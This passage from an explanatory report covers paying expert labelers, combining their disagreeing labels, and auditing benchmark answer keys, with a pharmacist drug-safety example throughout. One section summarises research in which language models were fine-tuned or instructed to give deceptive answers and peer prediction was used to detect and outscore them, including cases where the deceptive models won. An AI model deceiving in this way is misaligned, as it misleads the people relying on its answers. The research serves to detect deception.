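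Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of checks needed under any of the schemes they examined. Suppose a senior pharmacist replaces the colleague in Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, and the developer multiplies the score by $488. If the developer pays a fixed amount for unchecked answers, checking 10% of answers is enough to make careful work worth the effort. If it instead uses peer prediction for the unchecked answers, with the same multiplier, it has to check at least 42% before careful work pays everyone better than the warfarin shortcut. The extra checks are needed to outweigh the reward that peer prediction creates for coordinating.

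Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as "very wasteful of effort". Gao and colleagues count only the cost of checking and treat the rewards as free, an assumption that suits student grades better than pharmacists' pay. But they report that a system with random checks worked well over three years in a large class.

Shnayder and colleagues replied that a shortcut is harmless if careful judgments score higher than the shortcut can. This is correct, but the condition is hard to meet with two labels, because the highest possible score is then 0.5. Careful pharmacists reach it only if they never make a mistake and exactly half the answers are unsafe. Pharmacists who all click "unsafe" whenever a question has an odd number of words would score about 0.5 without judging any answers.

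Strangers are unlikely to think of that rule, so it may not matter much. A chatbot is a much more likely shortcut. If two pharmacists paste every question into the same chatbot, and it is right 80% of the time, they always agree and score 0.435. That is more than twice what they would score by answering on their own, and their labels are worse.

For the drug answers, spot checks are clearly the better basis for pay. Peer comparisons can still help the developer decide whom to check, and Gao and colleagues suggest basing the rate of checks on people's reports. A careful pharmacist would average less than 0.10 over 100 shared answers at most about one time in 20, so a score that low is a good reason for a senior pharmacist to look more closely. Spot checks are less useful for questions of tone or taste, because no senior pharmacist's opinion is the correct one.

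### Schemes for comparisons and uneven bonuses

Most peer prediction schemes don't suit comparisons between two answers, because they treat items as interchangeable. Comparisons are connected to each other, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, use that connection to set pay. One pharmacist compares answers A and B, a second compares C and B, and a third compares C and A. If the first pharmacist honestly prefers A, then B is probably weak and A is probably strong, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The first pharmacist therefore earns a dollar for choosing A if the second chose C, and loses a dollar if the third chose C. For choosing B, the first pharmacist earns a dollar if the second chose B, and loses a dollar if the third chose A.

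Suppose every ranking of the three answers is equally likely and pharmacists pick the better of any two 80% of the time. An honest choice then earns 12 cents on average, a dishonest one loses 12 cents, and always choosing the first answer shown earns nothing. To pay for a 15-minute comparison, the developer would have to multiply these amounts by 125.

Chen and colleagues tested the payments on existing data about people's preferences for sushi and about users of the music site Last.fm. Honest reports earned more than misreports, although the data didn't fit the theory perfectly. But shortcuts are a problem here too. If all three pharmacists choose the longer answer, each averages 33 cents, almost three times as much as an honest pharmacist. Developers already have trouble with experts' preference for long answers, and this scheme could make that problem worse.

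Buyers rarely pay in strict proportion to a score. Instead, they give a bonus to anyone above a threshold, or to the best tenth. A strategy whose scores are lower on average but vary more can then earn more than honesty. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) looked for schemes under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any threshold. They found that no existing scheme does this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two possible answers.

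### Peer prediction between language models

Labels are easy to compare, but explanations of why an answer is dangerous are not, because two pharmacists will word them differently. A language model can still compare them by measuring how well one text predicts another. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) applied this idea to written reviews, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to score and train other language models. The participants in their experiments were all models, not paid experts.

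Their method works as follows.

1. Several models answer the same question, usually in 300 to 1,000 words.
2. The software picks one answer as the source and another as the target.
3. A separate model, the predictor, calculates how probable the target answer is, first without seeing the source answer and then after seeing it.
4. The source's score goes up if its answer made the target more probable and down if it made the target less so.
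5. The software repeats this for every pair of answers and every predictor, and adds up the results.

In symbols, each pair adds this amount to the score of source `s`:

`log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t)`

`A_s` is the source's answer and `A_t` is the target's. If reading `A_s` raises the probability of `A_t` from 10% to 30%, the source gains 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the source loses 0.69. An informative answer should do well even when the target is wrong, because someone who understands a hard problem can often guess what mistakes others will make.

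For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including medicine and law, and hid the correct answers from the training process. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers restored most of its lost accuracy. This worked better than training on an AI judge's direct ratings of each answer, even when the judge had 7 billion weights and the predictor had only 135 million.

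In a separate test, the judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the predictor. Qiu and colleagues compare the predictor to a juror. A capable juror can mostly work out the case alone, but a weak one relies on witnesses and is therefore more affected by both honest testimony and lies.

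The results for ordinary correctness are less impressive. The table shows how closely the scores of each method correlated with whether answers were right.

| Weights in the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

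Correlations with a right-or-wrong result tend to be low, so how they compare matters more than their size. The largest judge did best overall, and peer prediction with the largest predictor favored wrong answers. A developer would therefore have to test several predictors on questions with known answers before trusting one, as Qiu and colleagues recommend. The correlation also varied by subject, averaging 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Advice to patients combines medical facts with matters of tone, so its correlation could fall anywhere in that range.

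The method can also reward lies if enough participants tell them. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive models outscored honest ones once half the participants were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter predictor did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the participants and predictors share the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another, honest answers are an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. They call this assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. A second theorem allows beliefs to differ if the participants and predictors are numerous and come from the same varied population. With two possible answers, mild disagreement and a modest tolerance for error, their formula requires more than 600 participants and as many predictors. The training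 experiment used four participants and one predictor.

The experiments show that the scores can pick out useful training data, but they don't test the incentives. The four models weren't trying to raise their scores when they wrote their answers, and they had no reason to save time by being careless. A pharmacist paid according to such a score would have a reason to look for shortcuts and could share them with colleagues.

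## Combining the answers when experts disagree

Well-paid pharmacists still disagree. If three careful pharmacists, each right 90% of the time, judge all 2,000 drug answers, they will split on about 540 of them. The reward model is trained on one target for each answer, so the developer has to combine the three judgments into a single label or number.

### Majority votes and weighted votes

The simplest method is to use the majority answer. If the three pharmacists make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, which leaves 56 wrong labels in the batch instead of the 200 from a single pharmacist.

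Majority vote works badly when skill is uneven. If one pharmacist is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the two weaker pharmacists.

Weighting each vote by the voter's reliability is better still. Suppose the strong pharmacist says "unsafe" and the two weaker ones say "safe". The developer can compare how probable these three votes are in each case:

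- If the answer is unsafe: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- If the answer is safe: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

If safe and unsafe answers were equally common, the chance that this one is unsafe would be 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%. But only 20% of the chatbot's answers are unsafe. Accounting for that gives 0.144 × 0.2 = 0.0288 for unsafe and 0.036 × 0.8 = 0.0288 for safe, so the chance is 50%. Majority vote would have labeled the answer "safe" without recording this uncertainty.

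The same calculation is equivalent to a weighted vote in which a person with accuracy `a` gets a weight of `ln(a / (1 − a))`. The weight is 2.20 for the strong pharmacist, 0.41 for each weak one, and zero for someone who tosses a coin. If the two labels are equally common, six weak pharmacists are needed to outvote the strong one.

### The Dawid-Skene method

To weight the pharmacists' answers, the developer needs to know how accurate each pharmacist is. Gold questions can measure this, but Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it without any known answers. They wanted to estimate the error rates of people who record facts about patients when nobody knows the true facts.

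1. **Guess the answers.** The developer starts with the majority vote on each drug answer.
2. **Estimate each pharmacist's error rates.** Treating those guesses as true, the developer counts how often each pharmacist says "unsafe" about unsafe answers, and how often about safe ones. It also counts the share of answers that are unsafe.
3. **Re-estimate the answers.** The developer uses those rates to calculate the probability that each answer is unsafe, as in the example above.
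4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3** until the numbers stop changing. An answer with a 70% chance of being unsafe now counts as 0.7 of an unsafe answer and 0.3 of a safe one.

Step 3 uses this formula:

`Odds that the answer is unsafe = u / (1 − u) × R_1 × R_2 × … × R_k`

Here `u` is the estimated share of unsafe answers, and `k` is the number of pharmacists. For the label pharmacist `j` chose, `R_j` is how often they give that label to unsafe answers divided by how often they give it to safe ones. A pharmacist who always clicks "safe" has an `R` of 1, so their vote doesn't affect the result.

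Suppose three pharmacists with true accuracies of 90%, 90% and 60% label the 2,000 answers. Measured against the majority vote, they appear to be 91%, 91% and 67% accurate. This overestimates the third pharmacist's accuracy because their own vote helped decide the majority. Another round of estimation gives 90%, 90% and 62%, and the next lowers the third to 61%.

With the correct error rates, choosing the more probable label for each answer leaves 92 wrong labels, compared with 164 for majority vote. However, it misses 76 unsafe answers, while majority vote misses 33. When the two good pharmacists disagree, "safe" is the more probable label because few answers are unsafe. A developer worried about missing unsafe answers should keep the probabilities and flag every answer with more than, say, a 10% chance of being unsafe.

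Estimating separate error rates for safe and unsafe answers can make the combined labels much more accurate. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, with three labels per item. When the annotators' error rates differed between the two categories, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, while majority vote and a simple reliability weighting each recovered 79.4%. When error rates didn't depend on the category and no annotator was adversarial, Dawid-Skene led by only about three percentage points.

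The method also needs people to label the same items. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar point out in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) that buyers rarely collect more than three to five labels per item, and that with so few, the gain over majority vote is often too small to interest them. When each item has only one label, that label is always the majority, so the method rates everyone as perfectly accurate. Khetan and colleagues instead train a model on the labels and use its predictions as the initial estimate of the correct answers. A careful person's labels will match those predictions more often than a guesser's will, provided each person labels enough items.

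### When experts share mistakes

Dawid-Skene assumes that people make their mistakes independently. That assumption fails if, as before, two pharmacists paste every question into the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, while a third works alone and is right 90% of the time. The majority vote is always the chatbot's answer, so Step 2 rates the two chatbot users as perfect and the third pharmacist as 74% accurate. Step 3 returns the same labels, and repeating the steps doesn't change them. The developer ends up with labels that are 80% accurate and may fire its most accurate pharmacist.

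Honest experts share mistakes too, for example when they all trained from the same outdated textbook. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of voters who are right:

`Variance = p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)`

If `N` voters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of them being right is `ρ`, they are equivalent to only `N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)` independent voters. When `ρ` is 0.3, three pharmacists are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, 30 are equivalent to 3.1, and no number is equivalent to more than about 3.3.

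AI judges are especially prone to making the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that a method that assumes judges err independently can keep getting a constant share of answers wrong however many judges vote, even if each judge is better than chance. Their alternative estimates which judges tend to vote together and gives their agreement less weight. It beat the classical methods on three real datasets with six AI judges.

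Gold questions, which have known answers, are a simpler protection for pharmacists because they don't depend on colleagues' labels and they show whether two people keep missing the same questions.

### Discussion and senior experts

The developer could also ask the pharmacists to settle their disagreements by talking. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, first alone and then in two panels of three that discussed their disagreements online. Each panel's majority vote was more reproducible than single readings for all six findings, which included fractures and collapsed lungs. Discussion made the results for some findings more reproducible still, and two rounds settled most disputes. But two panels can agree and both be wrong, so this is evidence of consistency more than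 accuracy.

Discussion is expensive for the number of labels it corrects. If three pharmacists spend ten minutes on each of the 540 disputed answers, their time costs $16,200. The majority is already right in 486 of those cases, so discussion can correct at most 54 labels, at a cost of at least $300 each. It can also introduce errors if people defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. The developer should record everyone's independent vote before any discussion, and save discussion for gold questions and test sets, where one wrong label does more damage.

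Some teams bring in a third expert only when two can't agree. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum specialists settled five disputed cases between themselves and sent seven to a colleague with more experience. For privacy reasons, that colleague decided the cases from written summaries without seeing the X-rays, and so had less information than the two specialists.

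### Slips, unclear questions and differences of opinion

All these methods assume there is one right answer. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) distinguish disagreement caused by the difficulty of the item, stable differences between people, and momentary lapses. They also allow for tasks where the correct answer can differ from person to person. They found evidence for all of these in a dataset of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another.

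For the drug answers, the developer can test for three common causes of disagreement.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Show the same pharmacist the answer again some weeks later | The pharmacist changes the label |
| Ambiguous question | Add the missing details and ask new pharmacists | The disagreement disappears |
| Difference of professional opinion | Ask both sides for their reasons | They accept the same facts but weigh them differently |

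Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with "my blood thinner", and two pharmacists disagree because one assumes warfarin and the other low-dose aspirin. Naming the drug should end that dispute. But two competent pharmacists who know the same facts may still disagree about how much risk a patient should be free to take, and so about whether an answer that permits one dose, with a clear warning about bleeding, is safe enough.

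Asking experts for written reasons also exposes ignorance, which repeating the question can't, because a mistaken expert's reasons will contain a false statement that someone can look up. Running these tests on 50 of the disputed answers should be enough to show which cause of disagreement is most common.

### Training on the whole spread of answers

If experts really do hold different opinions, a majority vote hides the disagreement. Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay tweets that a mostly straight group of labelers might rate as harmless. Rather than use the majority answer, the developer can train the model to predict the share of votes for each answer. If two of three pharmacists say "unsafe", the model learns to predict 67% for "unsafe", using the same loss as for a probability stated by one pharmacist.

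Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small classifiers on top of existing models, once on the majority label and once on the full spread of labels. They compared the two approaches on three datasets, which covered ambiguous photographs, the politeness of texts, and whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | People per item | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, full spread | Distance from people's answers, majority label | Distance, full spread |
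|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the spread of human answers. Training on the spread reduced the divergence on every dataset, while accuracy rose on one and barely changed on the others. The models also became more uncertain on the items that divided people. The more useful finding is that accuracy didn't suffer, since a model trained on the spread would be expected to predict it better. Singh and colleagues tested only classifiers, and the result may not hold for a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning.

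Three votes on an item give a poor estimate of how opinions on it are spread. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) used a simple method to handle this with images. They showed the model one vote per image at a time, changing the vote on each pass through the data, instead of averaging the votes. With only 5 to 50 votes per image, this predicted the full spread better than training on the average did, though they ran just five training runs per setting. With all the votes available, the two methods did equally well, and both clearly beat majority vote.

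The developer should train on Dawid-Skene's probability for questions of fact and on the spread of answers for differences of judgment. Suppose one of three careful pharmacists says "unsafe" and two say "safe". The share of "unsafe" votes is 33%, but given the pharmacists' accuracy and the 20% base rate, the chance that the correct answer is "unsafe" is only 3%. Training on 33% would teach the model to treat a mistake as a reasonable opinion.

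### Measuring agreement

Buyers often judge a batch of labels by how often the labelers agree, but raw agreement is misleading when one label is common. Two people who each click "unsafe" at random 5% of the time agree on 90.5% of answers, more often than two careful pharmacists, who agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

`κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

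Cohen's kappa is the amount by which two people's agreement exceeds chance, divided by the most it could exceed chance. Chance agreement is how often their answers to unrelated questions match, which Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment scheme also subtracts. The careful pharmacists agree 82% of the time, and their chance agreement is 61.5%, so their kappa is 0.205 / 0.385, or 0.53. The random clickers' kappa is zero. Fleiss's kappa also corrects for chance agreement, but works for more than two people.

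Kappa is also flawed, because it falls when one label is rare, even if people are just as accurate. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and rises instead. This table shows two pharmacists who are always 90% accurate.

| Share of answers that are unsafe | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Chance that a colleague confirms an "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 82% |
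| 20% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 65% |
| 2% | 82% | 0.12 | 0.77 | 22% |

Kappa is low in the last row because most of the pharmacists' "unsafe" labels are now false alarms, not because the pharmacists got worse. The last column is easier to interpret than either statistic, and a developer should report it alongside them.

A high kappa is impressive on a lopsided dataset, where raters would often agree by chance. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, three specialists all agreed on 97.5% of cases, and 91% of the images they agreed on showed no lesion. Fleiss's kappa was still 0.921, and AC1 was 0.981. Graders of diabetic eye disease usually reach a kappa of only 0.40 to 0.65, according to *Different fundus imaging modalities and technical factors in AI screening*.

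### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional work and is a good example of how much experts disagree about complex tasks. The researchers recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each professional turned a piece of their actual work into a task, with a request, any reference files and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or legal memo. Other experts reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks at least three times.

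For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared models' work with the human professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour, and there were nine per task for each model. At a pharmacist's $60 an hour, the comparisons would cost at least $119,000 per model, which explains why OpenAI also built an automatic grader.

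Each grader's verdict counted as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was, and 0.5 for a tie. The team measured agreement like this:

`Agreement = average of (1 − |first verdict − second verdict|)`

Two human experts agreed 70.8% of the time by this measure, and the automatic grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the grader's improvement over chance was about three quarters as large as a human expert's. The grader did worse on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it was an OpenAI model and models tend to favor their own answers.

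Agreement was highest for the weakest models, because experts nearly always preferred the human's work to theirs. As with any common label, a verdict this common produces a lot of agreement by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't use kappa because their verdicts are ordered, with a tie in the middle. But weighted versions of kappa handle ordered verdicts, and would have shown how much of the 70.8% agreement was due to chance.

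The experts behind the 70.8% figure may have disagreed for reasons other than carelessness. They rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, so unclear tasks probably explain only part of the disagreement. They also judged style, layout and relevance, on which professionals can reasonably differ. Asking graders to score accuracy and presentation separately would help to distinguish disagreements about accuracy from differences in taste.

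### More judgments per answer, or more answers

With $60,000, the developer can buy three judgments on each of 2,000 answers or one judgment on each of 6,000. The chatbot can write the extra 4,000 answers for almost nothing.

For training, labeling more items once is usually better than labeling fewer items several times. As a rough rule from learning theory, a label that is right with probability `a`, and wrong only at random, is worth `(2a − 1)²` of a perfect label. The 6,000 single labels are then worth about 3,840 perfect ones, and the 2,000 majority votes about 1,780. Khetan and colleagues reached the same conclusion in image experiments, and proved that labeling more items once is better when workers are accurate enough. Repeated labels can be worth buying when workers are less accurate than that, and are also worth buying when items are scarce, such as records of real patients.

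Additional judgments of the same item quickly lose value. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) measured how well some people's labels for the emotion in a line of dialogue predicted another person's label. A second label improved the prediction by only about a third as much as the first.

The developer still needs more than one pharmacist to judge some of the answers, so that it can estimate error rates and find unclear questions. It could send 4,800 answers to one pharmacist each and 400 answers to three, which also uses 6,000 judgments. If it wants a majority vote on every answer, it should ask two pharmacists first and a third only when they disagree. For 2,000 answers, this costs $43,600 instead of $60,000 and gives the same labels. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a more general method, which stops buying labels for an image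 once the estimated label is likely enough to be correct. This method covered roughly 23% to 50% more images for the same money.

Hiring cheaper labelers is another way to get more labels from a budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared accurate labels at $1 each with weak ones at 10 cents. Buying only weak labels worked best on budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $64 and $1,024, and buying only accurate labels worked best above that. A developer that can afford thousands of pharmacists' labels therefore has little reason to add less accurate ones from students.

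For test sets, however, the right balance between rating more items and getting more ratings per item depends on what the developer measures. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating every document once ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. But Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between two models and found that the cheapest reliable design almost always had more than ten people per item. Extra people helped most with measures that use the full spread of answers. The simulation drew each response separately, so it didn't account for each person's habits across items. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number of raters for one measure on a chatbot-safety dataset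 rose from 40 to 100.

The developer should therefore spend most of its money on having pharmacists review more answers if it wants to test whether its model catches dangerous drug answers. It might spend $10,000 on having ten pharmacists review each of 100 answers to test whether the model is unsure where pharmacists disagree.

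## How paid experts cut corners or aim at the wrong target

Asking more pharmacists helps when their mistakes are independent, but a badly chosen bonus can push all of them toward the same mistake. Most developers keep their payment rules private. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known question sets, published theirs, so outsiders can compare what each project paid for with what it got. Both are tests for AI models, not training data, so a wrong answer in them distorts scores instead of teaching a model something false. But buyers of training data face the same temptation as test makers, because they also want questions their model can't answer yet.

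### Two tests with public payment rules

GPQA (2023) consists of difficult four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An expert wrote each question, then two other experts in the field and three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it. The outsiders could search the web. The writer earned bonuses when the experts chose the intended answer and when the outsiders didn't. The people answering were also offered large bonuses for correct answers, and the outsiders spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

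An ambiguous question makes one of the writer's two bonuses easier to earn and the other harder. Outsiders will get it wrong, but the experts usually will too. If two experts have to guess among four options, both will pick the writer's answer only about 6% of the time.

Even so, the experts chose the writers' intended answer only 65% of the time, compared with 34% for the outsiders, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the expert described having made a mistake, so GPQA's makers put agreement at 74%. Up to 26% of the questions may therefore have been faulty. To address this, the makers limited GPQA Diamond, the part that developers usually report, to 198 questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made an obvious mistake.

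The best model now scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, which means its answers differ from the official ones on only about seven questions. This suggests that few of the official answers are wrong, but a model could also score well by memorizing the answers or by learning to predict the writers' mistakes.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI designed Humanity's Last Exam to be harder, and invited experts around the world to submit questions with short, checkable answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool that paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

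*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature* by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, describes a benchmark limited to questions that several leading models got wrong. People made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the writers improve their questions, and the final set, of which 2,500 are public, was chosen in a second round of review. But reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

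| | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Money for writers | Bonuses that depended on how experts and outsiders answered | Prizes for the 550 questions that the organizers liked best |
| Condition for entry | No requirement to defeat a model | Leading models had to fail |
| Check on the answer | Two experts tried the question themselves | Reviewers could skip a full check that took over five minutes |
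| Expert disagreement | Up to 26%, before selection | 15.4% in the public set |

The two projects spent similar amounts per question in very different ways. GPQA estimates that each question took roughly half an hour to write, half an hour for the two experts and an hour for the three outsiders, at almost $100 an hour. That is about $200 a question, three quarters of it for checking. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam also come to $200 per public question, but all of that went to writers. Reviewing cost extra, though the five-minute rule limited how much checking the organizers could expect.

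### What auditors found in Humanity's Last Exam

After releasing the questions, the organizers invited the public to report errors. Scale AI removed the questions in which people found serious faults, ended the program on March 21, 2025, and settled on a final set of 2,500.

Four months later FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse used its own AI agent for much of the checking, along with independent specialists, so some of its verdicts may be wrong too.

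One disputed question asked how long a single-dose glass ampule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, but FutureHouse and an outside expert concluded from the relevant standard that this limit applied to vials and that an ampule must be used immediately. Another question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. It probably isn't a gas at room temperature, and some chemists doubt that it is noble. A model's answer to this question would show little about how well it knows chemistry.

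Phan and colleagues responded by commissioning another review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, well below FutureHouse's figure. But when they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, the rate rose to 25%. Much of the gap therefore comes from how many reviewers must object before an answer counts as doubtful.

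They also pointed out that physicians often disagree about complex health questions, and HealthBench did show this. But HealthBench asked physicians to judge the quality of advice, whereas Humanity's Last Exam required questions with a single answer that specialists would accept. An 18% disagreement rate is therefore a much more serious problem for Humanity's Last Exam.

The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* that FutureHouse had released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. The exam's original makers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they could keep updating, and have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

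The most thorough public revision of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) comes from Alibaba. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), outside specialists examined each question, its answer and the reasoning behind it. Several AI models also attempted every question eight times. Internal experts then made the final decisions, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain.

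These figures overstate the original's flaws, because many of the revisions changed only the written reasoning, which graders ignore. The models' scores give a better idea of how many items had a changed question or answer. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 percentage points on the text-only items with such changes and 7.8 points on all text-only items, so those items must make up about 26% of the text-only total. Most of the other models' gains imply roughly the same share.

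Some of those changes only repaired garbled notation. But most of the answers that the reviewers faulted were wrong, including 71% of those in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

The revised answers are also open to dispute. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. The question was how often the larger model would accept the draft if both models were identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips round numbers differently when they process tokens one at a time than when they process them in groups. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is right in theory. An engineer who had seen these rounding differences on real hardware might prefer the original answer.

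AI models also helped find errors and propose corrections, which could bias the revised answers toward what models tend to say and exaggerate the gains. But GPT-5.2's score on the changed items rose from 14% to 52%, and this bias seems unlikely to explain such a large increase.

### How far the prizes are to blame

FutureHouse understandably blamed the incentives, since a muddled question can defeat a model just as a deep one can, and it takes less work to write. But the requirement that models fail would have put many errors in the test even if every writer had been honest and careful.

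Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer. Nearly all of those 3,500 questions would meet the requirement that models fail, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. Only 13,000 questions met the requirement in total, so up to 27% of them would have wrong answers. This estimate is crude, since one question could account for several attempts and a model might share the writer's mistake. But it shows that requiring models to fail can multiply the error rate by about five, even if everyone acts in good faith.

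A starting rate of 5% isn't pessimistic. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) cites research that found about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to be invalid. Revising the questions was enough to move DeepSeek-R1 from third-last to second place.

An expert is also more likely to make a mistake in a hard problem that takes two days than in one that takes two minutes. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models' scores rose after the corrections, but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

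GPQA is the most useful comparison. It paid its question writers for expert agreement, yet up to 26% of their questions may still have been faulty. Measured disagreement was no lower than in Humanity's Last Exam, although the two projects measured it differently and at different stages. Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA had two experts independently attempt every question, which allowed doubtful ones to be discarded. The prizes in Humanity's Last Exam probably did some harm, but the lack of this check seems to have done more. Being sure would require running the same contest under two payment rules, which nobody has done.

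The same problem could easily arise in the drug-safety project. Suppose the developer asks pharmacists for 100 questions and keeps those where the chatbot's answer differs from the official one. Five have a wrong official answer, and the chatbot fails on 20% of the other 95. The developer keeps 19 good questions and 5 bad ones, so 21% of the official answers in the final set are wrong. If the developer trains the chatbot on them, it will reward the chatbot for giving patients wrong answers.

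A second pharmacist can catch most of the bad questions by answering all 24 without seeing the official answers, at a cost of $240. If this pharmacist gives the official answer to 90% of the good questions and 10% of the bad ones, about 17 good questions and an average of half a bad one remain, so the error rate falls to about 3%. Paying the writer only when the second pharmacist agrees also removes the reward for writing muddled questions. The developer loses two good questions, but it can recover them by having the two pharmacists compare their reasons.

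Models can help developers decide which expert answers to recheck. After Zhai and colleagues corrected the answers, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy on the changed items fell from 63 to 28 on a 100-point scale. Much of the model's apparent overconfidence came from questions it had answered correctly but whose official answers were wrong. If several models confidently give the same answer and the pharmacist gave a different one, the developer should pay for another review before using the question in training.

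### Answers written by a chatbot

An expert who is paid to write can also save time by having a chatbot do it. This was already common in ChatGPT's first year. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to shorten the abstracts of medical papers. The researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries came from a language model, based on the workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognize AI-written text. The workers were anonymous and the tasks were small and dull, so the figure is weak evidence about licensed professionals in 2026.

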